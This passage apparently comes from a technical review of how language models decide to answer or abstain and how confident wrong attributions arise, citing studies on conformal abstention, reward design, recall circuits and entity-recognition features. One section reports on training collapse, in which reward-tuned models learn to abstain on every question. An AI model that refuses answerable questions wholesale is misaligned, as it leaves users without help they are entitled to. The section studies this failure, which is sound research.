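The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it let through far more answers. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9 neither method did much better than never answering. Recalibration was essential, since a cutoff of 0.75 on the raw P(True) scored 0.65, below the 0.75 a system gets by never answering.

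In that comparison, the labelled answers came from the same mix of questions as the test. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the advantage disappeared. At *t* = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored below never answering, and 0.071 points below the "I abstain" line. At *t* = 0.5, it no longer beat the line either. This is probably because answers with the same P(True) score are right less often on PopQA, so the curve overstated their chance of being right. A curve fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but this did much less harm, and it still beat the line by 0.104 points at *t* = 0.5.

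A developer therefore needs labelled questions like the ones users will ask, though perhaps not very many. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at *t* = 0.75, 100 labelled questions were too few to do better than never answering, but 200 were enough, and using 2,540 improved the result only slightly.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention uses an adapted form of conformal prediction to choose a cutoff, which gives a guarantee about the error rate that recalibration does not. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to each question from the model and count how many agree. The system answers if the count reaches the cutoff and otherwise abstains.

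To set the cutoff, they use *n* labelled questions and a tolerated error rate *α*. For each possible cutoff, they count *k*, the number of those questions that the system would answer wrongly. They then choose the lowest cutoff for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 199 labelled questions and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the cutoff may let through at most 9 wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is also wrong. With fewer than 19 labelled questions, no cutoff can meet a 5% limit, and the system has to abstain on everything.

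The guarantee limits the probability of answering a new question wrongly to at most *α*. This probability is calculated over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only 20% of questions, an *α* of 5% allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong. The guarantee therefore doesn't enforce a threshold such as "only answer if 75% sure", which concerns only the answers given.

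The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of labelled questions the developer could have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a cutoff that is too low, and the basic theorem alone doesn't rule out a true error rate of 2*α* for up to half of all sets. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give stricter versions that hold for most individual sets, but these have a looser limit or require more abstention.

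The method assumes only exchangeability, which means the labelled questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same source satisfy this assumption. Using a cutoff set on TriviaQA for PopQA violates it, so the guarantee would not hold in the same case where Moon's external threshold failed.

The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, but the model then abstains more often. Repeated errors that agreement fails to detect still appear among the labelled questions and raise the cutoff. In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, agreement led to much less abstention than token probabilities on questions with long answers, and about the same amount on TriviaQA.

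Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care more about the chance that an answer they receive is right. Their method fixes the share of questions to answer, then derives a lower limit on that chance. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the system releases half of them while keeping 75% of the right ones. The chance that a released answer is right is then about 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90%. The limit is less secure than it appears, because the derivation assumes that the share of right answers is exactly the same for new questions as in the labelled set, when the two match only on average.

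Across six datasets, 75.0% of the answers Xu and colleagues' system gave were correct. At an error penalty of 3, that accuracy earns the same score as never answering.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decide when to abstain. In refusal tuning, they first find out which questions the model gets right, then train it to answer those and say "I don't know" to the rest. Despite its name, the method usually teaches abstention rather than policy refusal. The best-known version is R-Tuning, from 2024. A model trained this way has a single level of caution, set by its training examples.

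Moon tried to make that level adjustable. He trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, each with a stated threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, to answer only if the recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold. The model then answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised its coverage at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made coverage fall as the threshold rose (64%, 27% and 5% at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75), but the added instruction still undid the abstention. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored better at the unseen threshold of 0.75 than it would have by never answering, though Moon ran that test only once.

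In reinforcement learning, the model generates several replies to a question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely, so no target reply is needed. A three-way reward gives different values to right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) uses +1, 0 and −1, respectively. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − *t*, 0 and −*t*, which has the same break-even point as an error penalty of *L*.

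Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a model gives four replies to "Who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*?" during training. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three.

| Reply | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anne Brontë" | 0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| "Charlotte Brontë" (first) | −0.75 | −0.17 | −0.58 |
| "Charlotte Brontë" (second) | −0.75 | −0.17 | −0.58 |
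| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.42 | +0.42 |

Training makes the right answer and the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely. If wrong answers and abstentions both earned 0, "I don't know" would have the same advantage as the wrong answer "Charlotte Brontë", so training would not favor it.

The threshold has an effect only if the replies include both answers and abstentions. If the model had given one right answer and three wrong ones, the advantages would be +1 and −0.33 whatever *t* was, because changing *t* shifts all four rewards equally. The threshold therefore has little effect on the training of a model that almost never abstains.

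### Collapse into always abstaining

The opposite problem, where all four replies are "I don't know", is more serious. Every reward is then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *KARL* (2026) describes how fixed three-way rewards can drive a model into this state. Many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always has the higher advantage. The model abstains more and more until it stops producing the answers that could show it was too cautious.

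Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, prove that a KL penalty, which developers often add to limit drift from the original model, can't be relied on to stop a model from learning to abstain on every question. There are two reasons. First, the penalty for always abstaining is finite. If the original model abstains on every question with probability 0.2, the penalty is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.6, multiplied by a weight that developers usually keep small. At the weight of 0.04 that Terven and colleagues used, it is 0.06 points per question. Their untrained model scored −0.14 on TriviaQA, so switching to total abstention would raise its score by more than twice the penalty.

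Second, the reward and the penalty both weaken as the model nears total abstention. Their effect on the model is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull back towards its original behaviour becomes about 25 times weaker. Che and colleagues show that measuring the drift in the reverse direction would help, because the penalty for total abstention would then be infinite.

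Collapse isn't inevitable. In *TruthRL*, abstention rose during training on one group of questions and fell on another. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha et al., 2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Making one model follow many thresholds seems harder. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model trained with varying penalties responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when penalties were high.

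### Trained policies against a separate selector

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with external selection on Qwen3-14B. They trained four versions to answer or abstain, three with rewards that depended on the threshold in the prompt and one with a fixed penalty for errors. They also built two external systems that judged the original model's answers. The first, a filter, applied a cutoff to recalibrated P(True). The second, a selector, was a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict which were right.

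The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. The second dataset, NQ-Open, consists of questions people typed into a search engine. Each cell gives coverage, selective risk and average score, where a model that never answers scores 0.

| System | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79% / 43% / −0.141 | 57% / 74% / −0.279 |
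| Reinforcement learning, fixed cost | 46% / 31% / −0.027 | 23% / 59% / −0.077 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 28% / 22% / +0.009 | 10% / 49% / −0.023 |
| Filter on recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% / 23.0% / +0.024 | 11% / 64% / −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% / 14.5% / +0.042 | 10% / 43% / −0.012 |

On TriviaQA the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came at the threshold of 0.85, where the filter answered only 2 of 2,000 questions while the selector answered 21%, with 11% of its answers wrong. At 0.65 the two had similar coverage, but 16% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the filter's. Refitting the filter's curve on the selector's 8,000 training labels didn't close the gap, so the selector had learned something about the answers that P(True) doesn't capture.

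None of the trained policies collapsed, and all of them did much better than the untrained model. But the differences between them varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell which training choices helped. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about 2 points, whether or not the threshold had affected the reward in training. The comparison with the selector was also uneven, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each policy from only 504. It is therefore fair evidence of what the policies can achieve with little training, but much weaker evidence of the limits of reinforcement learning.

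On NQ-Open, every system scored lower than it would have by never answering. The selector was trained on TriviaQA, and 46% of its answers were wrong at a threshold that allows 35%, and 34% at one that allows 15%. Part of this shortfall comes from grading that required an exact match with a listed answer. In an audit of 150 replies from both datasets, 40 of the 62 marked wrong by exact matching were actually correct. The sample was not random, so that proportion can't be applied to the rest. Correcting just those 40 replies raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt.

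## How confident wrong attributions arise

A threshold stops a wrong answer only if the system's confidence in that answer is low. It doesn't stop a confident wrong attribution, in which the system is highly confident in a false link between two real things. A system might credit Voltaire with the line about defending to the death someone's right to speak, which Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote in a 1906 book about him. It might name Geoffrey Hinton as an author of "Attention Is All You Need", which other researchers wrote. Or it might say that the *Washington Post* first published the Pentagon Papers, when the *New York Times* did.

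Attributing a real work to the wrong author is a different error from inventing one, and it is harder to notice. The dissertation titles that three chatbots gave for Adam Kalai were probably invented, and a reader who searches for an invented title finds nothing. A reader who searches for a misattributed paper finds it, and notices the error only if she also compares the authors' names.

### Writing a valid statement and recognising one

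Kalai and colleagues trace many false statements, including both of these kinds, to pretraining. Their argument compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Divide all the plausible statements on a subject into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. In the recognition test, half the items come from the training text, which the argument assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It counts as labelling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then

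error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false. The term *δ* measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements it rates above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

Suppose the subject is one person's birthday and the training text never mentions it. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, for a misclassification rate of 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so *δ* is 0, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

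The proof deals separately with the two ways to fail the test. The first is a false statement above the cutoff. Each one makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. The second is a valid statement below the cutoff. If *δ* is small, the model assigns about the right total probability to statements below the cutoff. Valid statements there can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so the rest goes to errors.

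Pretraining tends to make *δ* small and base models calibrated because it should already have made any simple adjustment that improves prediction. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its *δ* would be large because it would write that sentence far more often than it appears in the training text.

### Facts that appear once

Whether a model learns a fact depends on how the training text covers it. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

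The link between the two percentages comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing. Imagine that a text mentions ten birthdays: Einsein's four times, two other people's twice each, and two more people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so Turing's estimate is a 20% chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. The share of birthdays mentioned only once is therefore an estimate of how much the text has left out. The unavoidable errors are on the birthdays that never appeared. A model may well have memorised those that appeared once, though the short version of the theorem is easy to misread as saying that it will get them wrong.

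The main step of the proof is in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the date is independent of everything the model has learned, as if it were drawn at random after training. When half the test items are valid and half are errors, the model's labels for that person will therefore be right half the time on average, whichever dates it labels valid. Multiplying this misclassification rate of one half by the factor of 2 in the first theorem gives an error rate close to 1 for such people.

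The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by *N*, and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The table applies it to birthdays, with *s* = 20%, *m* = 364 and *δ* = 0.

| Training examples | Term that depends on *N* | Lowest possible error rate |
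|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | no limit |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% |

The 20% rule is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections. For those collections it can hardly be improved, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about *s*. The learner memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments largely support the relationship between errors, one-off facts and calibration.

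Replies about birthdays show the kind of guessing that the theorem describes. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A system that asked twice and compared the answers would probably have abstained, because the guesses differ.

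### How well the theorem fits attributions

Birthdays suit the theorem because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. The theorem also assumes that each fact has only one wording, that the training text has no errors, and that people's questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these last three assumptions fail.

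The assumption of randomness fits less well, because authorship follows patterns. Style, period and subject all narrow down who could have written a novel, so a model can do better than a random guess about a book whose author it never saw named. The formula also becomes uninformative when there are few candidates. If the only plausible authors of *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall* are the three Brontë sisters, *m* is 2 and the term 2/*m* is 1, which cancels the whole bound. A model could still name the wrong sister every time, but this would not follow from the theorem.

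Kalai and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't explain wrong references either. Publications usually appear many times in the training text, for example on the author's own page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once. Yet references have been a prominent source of false answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

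They illustrate this kind of fault with a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It must therefore assign the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases, so it errs at least half the time across the two, however often each sentence appeared in its training text. A model that had linked *The Tenant* only to the surname "Brontë" would have the same problem with the first name. More training text would help only if it changed what the model stores.

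For famous quotations, errors in the training text may be a simpler and more important cause. The preprint lists these errors as a separate factor because base models can reproduce them. The Voltaire line circulates widely under his name, so a model that learned this attribution has learned its text accurately, and its confidence would be high because many documents agree. Later training reduces some widespread misconceptions, but it is less likely to correct an attribution that few people question.

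### Can abstention prevent these errors?

Kalai and colleagues argue that wrong answers are inevitable only for base models, and they describe a system that would never give one. It uses a database to answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and a calculator for problems such as "3+8", and it says "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a system must be miscalibrated in the sense of *δ*. It no longer imitates the distribution of the training text, but later training is supposed to end that imitation anyway.

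Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, reach a less reassuring result for a system that accepts every wording of a question. In one of their examples, a patient can receive a drug through two chemotherapy treatments and needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. If the treatments deliver the drug at rates of 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is to use only the second, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every split of the dose between them takes the same time.

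The difficulty comes from rates that the question describes indirectly, for instance through a program that computes their digits. Two programs can produce the same digits for a very long time and then differ. Roughly speaking, a system that always answers has to stop checking at some point and choose a treatment, and a later digit can make that choice wrong. Given the code of such a system, Bastounis and colleagues can use it to generate the numbers for questions that the system will get wrong, even with more memory or computing time. If the system is written in MATLAB, one such question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's program.

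Yet if each problem comes in only one fixed wording, a specialised program exists that never answers wrongly. The database described by Kalai and colleagues avoids errors in much the same way, by declining any question it doesn't recognise. A system that accepts all wordings and is never wrong needs a time limit. After a set number of minutes, it either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". A longer limit lets it solve more problems, but it always abstains when the rates are exactly equal. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the limit is necessary, because no program can work out in advance which questions it should decline.

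They also prove that no separate checker, even a randomized one, can judge such answers with better than 50% reliability on every input. They conclude that a system of this kind can't be "almost sure". This result concerns the worst case, so a system can still be well calibrated on ordinary questions.

Both groups therefore treat abstention as the way to avoid wrong answers, and their results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Ravikumar adds that current language models don't strictly belong to the class of systems that Bastounis and colleagues' theorem covers.

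### How a model recalls a fact

The statistical account predicts that a pretrained model will guess, but doesn't explain why the model guesses one name rather than another. That depends on how the model retrieves facts from its weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). It used incomplete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" is the relation and "Apple" is the answer.

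A language model processes text in layers and keeps a separate hidden state for every token. Each layer adds two updates to that state. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens, and the other part, called an MLP, transforms each token's state without looking at the rest. Geva and colleagues found three steps:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs add many facts associated with the subject to the hidden state of its last token.
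2. Attention carries the relation to the last token of the statement, where the answer will appear.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token draws the matching fact out of the subject's hidden state.

The researchers converted the subject's state into a ranking of the model's vocabulary to see what information the state contained. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. That share fell by about 88% when they switched off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention instead.

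Blocking attention between chosen tokens over several neighbouring layers tests how information moves through the model. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced that probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. This order supports the account in which the relation reaches the last token first and then selects a fact about the subject.

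The selection greatly raises the answer's rank. In 68% of GPT-2's statements, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top token. In the subject's hidden state just before that update, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The subject's state thus contains many related words, and the right one usually starts well behind others.

This suggests that if the link between a novel and its author is weak, the later layers may extract a more strongly associated name. That wrong attribution would be an associated hallucination, a wrong answer produced through a strong learned link with the subject. But Geva and colleagues studied only statements that the models completed correctly, so they didn't observe this failure. Both models are also small and old, and the vocabulary ranking only approximately represents a hidden state, particularly in the early layers.

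### No record of the source

A language model has no catalogue of sources in which to check where a fact came from. During pretraining, every document slightly changes the same weights, and predicting the next token doesn't require a record of which document caused which change. Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and answers spread over 150 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in GPT-2. Some heads held hundreds of links. They also cite work by Hase and colleagues, who could change a stored fact by editing weights outside the places where earlier methods had located it.

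When a user asks "Where did you read that?", the model produces its reply the same way it produces any other answer. If the training text often named a newspaper together with the story, the model may name the right newspaper. Otherwise it may name one that usually covers such stories. Even a correct reply isn't a report of where the model's knowledge came from.

Labelling each training document with its source would give a model a source to recall. But the label would be stored in the weights like any other association, so the model could still recall it wrongly or attach it to a similar document. A system with search has an advantage because it can copy the source's name from the page it found instead of recalling it.

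### How a familiar name can suppress abstention

A chatbot should decline to answer when it lacks a fact, and after post-training it often does. Interpretability researchers have studied this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They broke its hidden states into features, patterns that become active for a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affect one another.

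In a chat, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model recognises a name or has an answer, other features become active and suppress the tendency to decline. The table shows four questions the researchers compared.

| Question | Reply | Features for a known name or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Active |
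| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declined | Too weak to suppress declining |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A well-known paper by other authors | Active, but weaker than for Jordan |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declined | Inactive |

Haiku credited Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Karpathy is a well-known deep-learning researcher and this is one of the field's best-known papers, so it is a sensible guess once the model has started to answer. The failure came earlier, when Haiku recognised Karpathy's name and this weakened its default tendency to decline, although it hadn't retrieved a paper he had written. For Batson, a less famous researcher, nothing offset that tendency and the model abstained.

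Interventions support this explanation. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them during the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". When the researchers suppressed the same features strongly enough during the Karpathy question, Haiku declined to answer. This last result is the most relevant because suppressing the features replaced a confident wrong attribution with an abstention, without giving the model any new information about Karpathy.

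The explanation is incomplete, however. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, although a simple version of the account predicts that it would. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so other parts of the model probably contribute. The Karpathy case shows that name recognition can produce a wrong attribution, but a single example is not enough to estimate how many wrong attributions have this cause.

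In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar signal in another model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these components indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. They trained the autoencoders on the base model, but changing these components also changed whether the chat version declined to answer. They infer that chat training reused a signal that already existed after pretraining.

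Ferrando and colleagues also found that the recognition components disrupt the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the last token. Those heads perform the third step of the recall process that Geva and colleagues described. Recognition may therefore affect both whether a model answers and what it can retrieve, although Ferrando and colleagues call their work on the retrieval effect an initial exploration.

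If a model can recognize a name without recalling the requested fact, the risk of a confident wrong attribution should be greatest for moderately familiar names rather than the most obscure ones. The model will tend to decline when a name was absent from its training data, and to answer correctly when the data covered the subject well. The risk is higher in between, where the name is familiar enough to keep the model from declining but the model can't recall the fact. Familiarity alone would therefore be a poor basis for an abstention threshold.

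*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up posted on a forum, gives a small example. Ferrando and colleagues had found the recognition features in this model using only English text, and the follow-up added Arabic. When asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, the model confidently placed it in Dubai. Changing the recognition features still affected the model's behaviour in the usual way, even though its information about the tower was false. The features respond to whether the model has something to recall about a name, whether or not it is true.

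## How associative cues change error rates

An associative cue can come from training, as when a model learns to link "Brontë" with Charlotte, or from the prompt. A prompt cue is an extra word or sentence that strengthens such a link. For example, a student might write "I've just finished *Jane Eyre*" before asking who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*. Researchers can test a prompt cue by asking the same question with and without it. To test a learned cue, they have to change the training text or compare subjects that the text covers differently.

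### Errors that resemble recall

"Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together. This link helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such errors look different from correct recall inside a model.

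The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 the same 12,293 incomplete statements about people, each missing a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For every answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A larger change meant that the answer depended more on the name. They labelled a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated if it was smaller.

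| Response | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's. The next table gives the AUROC of five signals for separating right answers from each kind of error.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
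|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly different Mistral figures, including 0.89 instead of 0.81, but the gap between the two kinds of error remains.)

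Token probability was no better than chance at detecting associated errors, so abstaining below a probability cutoff would withhold correct answers about as often as it withheld these errors. Agreement among five sampled answers detected them slightly better on LLaMA, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors.

A single overall score would hide this weakness. For a fixed signal such as token probability, the AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. For LLaMA, that gives 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 ≈ 0.80, which looks fairly good even though the signal performs at about chance for one error in six.

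Cheang and colleagues also trained two versions of LLaMA to abstain. One learned to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, and then abstained on 82% of new questions of that kind. The other learned from 1,000 associated errors and abstained on only 33% of new ones. The first model's other results are more informative because these two figures come from separately trained models. It abstained on 28% of associated errors, about as often as on questions that the original model had answered correctly (29.5%).

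Part of this result follows from the labelling. Errors count as associated only if they depend on the name more than the average right answer does, so a detector that flags weak dependence on the name will miss them. The labelling probably also favours confident errors, because blocking the name can change a distribution concentrated on one answer more than one already spread over many.

Cheang and colleagues accept that the attention result is expected, but cite separate tests in which they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token. Both states mattered about as much for associated errors as for right answers. This is good evidence that the selected errors use much the same recall pathway as correct answers. The tests can't establish how common such errors are, because a different cutoff would change the 16%.

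Errors can also be divided by whether the model is able to answer correctly at all. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes semantic illusions, where the model errs but can answer correctly when asked again in different or even the same words, from confabulations, where nothing done at the time of answering can correct the error. This division only partly overlaps with the earlier one. For example, a model that has learned a strong link to Charlotte but nothing about Anne would produce an associated error that no rewording could fix.

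### Popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues sorted the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often the training text mentions each person. The first three rows below give their results for LLaMA-3-8B, and the other rows are calculated from these.

| Per 100 responses | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 52 |
| Associated errors | 1 | 14 |
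| Unassociated errors | 94 | 34 |
| All errors | 95 | 48 |
| Associated share of all errors | 1% | 29% |
| Errors left after abstention training | 18 | 16 |

Total errors fall by about half, while the share that is hard to detect rises from about 1% to about 29%. The last row depends on the assumption, which the researchers did not test, that the model trained on unassociated errors would abstain at the same rates in both groups. If so, abstention would remove 81% of the errors about obscure people but only 66% of those about popular people, and associated errors would make up 62% of the remaining errors about popular people.

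After the same training, about 31% of the answers given about popular people would still be wrong, compared with 83% for obscure people. Three groups are also too broad to show whether the risk of error peaks at moderately familiar names, as the work on familiar-name signals suggests it might.

The link between popularity and errors may not extend far beyond facts about people. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) compares how often medical concepts occur in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries with how often a model hallucinates their codes. The correlation was −0.0386, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation. But frequency in hospital records may be a poor guide to frequency in training text, and recalling an arbitrary code is a different task from naming someone's father.

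### A surname that predicts a birthplace

Popular people differ from obscure ones in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a cue. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the cue by generating 20,000 profiles of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city.

Each person had a first name, a middle name and a surname. The researchers linked surnames to particular attributes, imitating real patterns such as the one between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces. With probability *ρ*, a person's attribute followed the surname. Otherwise it was a random draw from all *k* possible values, which could still match by luck:

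P(attribute matches surname) = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*.

With 100 possible cities, 1% of people have a match when *ρ* is 0, and about 90% do when *ρ* is 0.9. The profiles contain no false statements, so the models could not have copied their errors from the training text.

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on 10,000 of the people, using 50 descriptions of each. They then trained the models to answer questions about people in these descriptions and to respond "I don't know" to questions about other people. The other people's names came from the same distribution, so an unusual name could not indicate that a person was unknown.

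| Outcome | Models | Effect of a stronger surname cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers about known people | About 100 million to 1 billion parameters | Fewer at every size |
| Abstentions on unknown people | About 100 million to 1 billion parameters | Fewer at every size |
| Detection of answers about invented people | Models trained from scratch, and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters | Worse in both; most methods fail at *ρ* = 0.9 |

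The detection methods included token probability, entropy and classifiers trained on hidden states. Larger models were no more resistant to the effect than smaller ones. The effect isn't limited to models trained only on artificial profiles, because SmolLM2 was already a working language model when the researchers taught it about the invented people.

Wang and colleagues describe the loss of right answers as suppressed recall, but in the mid-sized model they examined more closely, nearly all the lost accuracy came from saying "I don't know". The model almost never gave a wrong answer about a person it knew. With a strong cue, it therefore abstained on people it knew and answered questions about people it didn't. One possible reason is that when the surname supplies most of the answers, the model has less need to store facts about individuals, and so has less information for deciding whether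 it knows someone.

The researchers count any answer about an unknown person as a failure, which is stricter than the scoring rule for abstention. At *ρ* = 0.9, the surname would give the right birthplace for about 90% of new people generated in the same way. With an error penalty of 3, answering scores better than abstaining when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct, so a model that guessed from the surname would be making the right choice. The cue causes errors for the remaining 10%, whose birthplaces break the pattern and who get a wrong answer with the same confidence as everyone else. The detection test doesn't measure these errors directly because it used people created by changing a known person's middle name, who have no true birthplace.

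The paper's theorem has the same limitation. It divides examples into a region where 99% of labels follow a pattern and another where labels are random. The predictor is a kind of regression that fits every training example and still generalises well. With enough data, its output in the patterned region approaches 0.98, the difference between 99% and 1%, even for examples it has never seen. Those predictions therefore pass any cutoff below 0.98, but 99% of them are right, so the high confidence is justified. The predictor can't tell which examples are the 1% of exceptions, which is a failure of discrimination rather than calibration. The theorem applies to neural networks only in the idealised limit of very wide layers.

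The wording of a question can act as a cue, as a name can. When Wang and colleagues tied a question's wording to the attribute it asked about, the AUROC of detection by token probability fell sharply from a nearly perfect level, and abstention on questions about unknown people also fell.

### Shared Wikipedia articles

For real models, nobody can set *ρ*. Wang and colleagues instead measured how often the names in a SimpleQA question and the names in a model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

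overlap = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning at least one.

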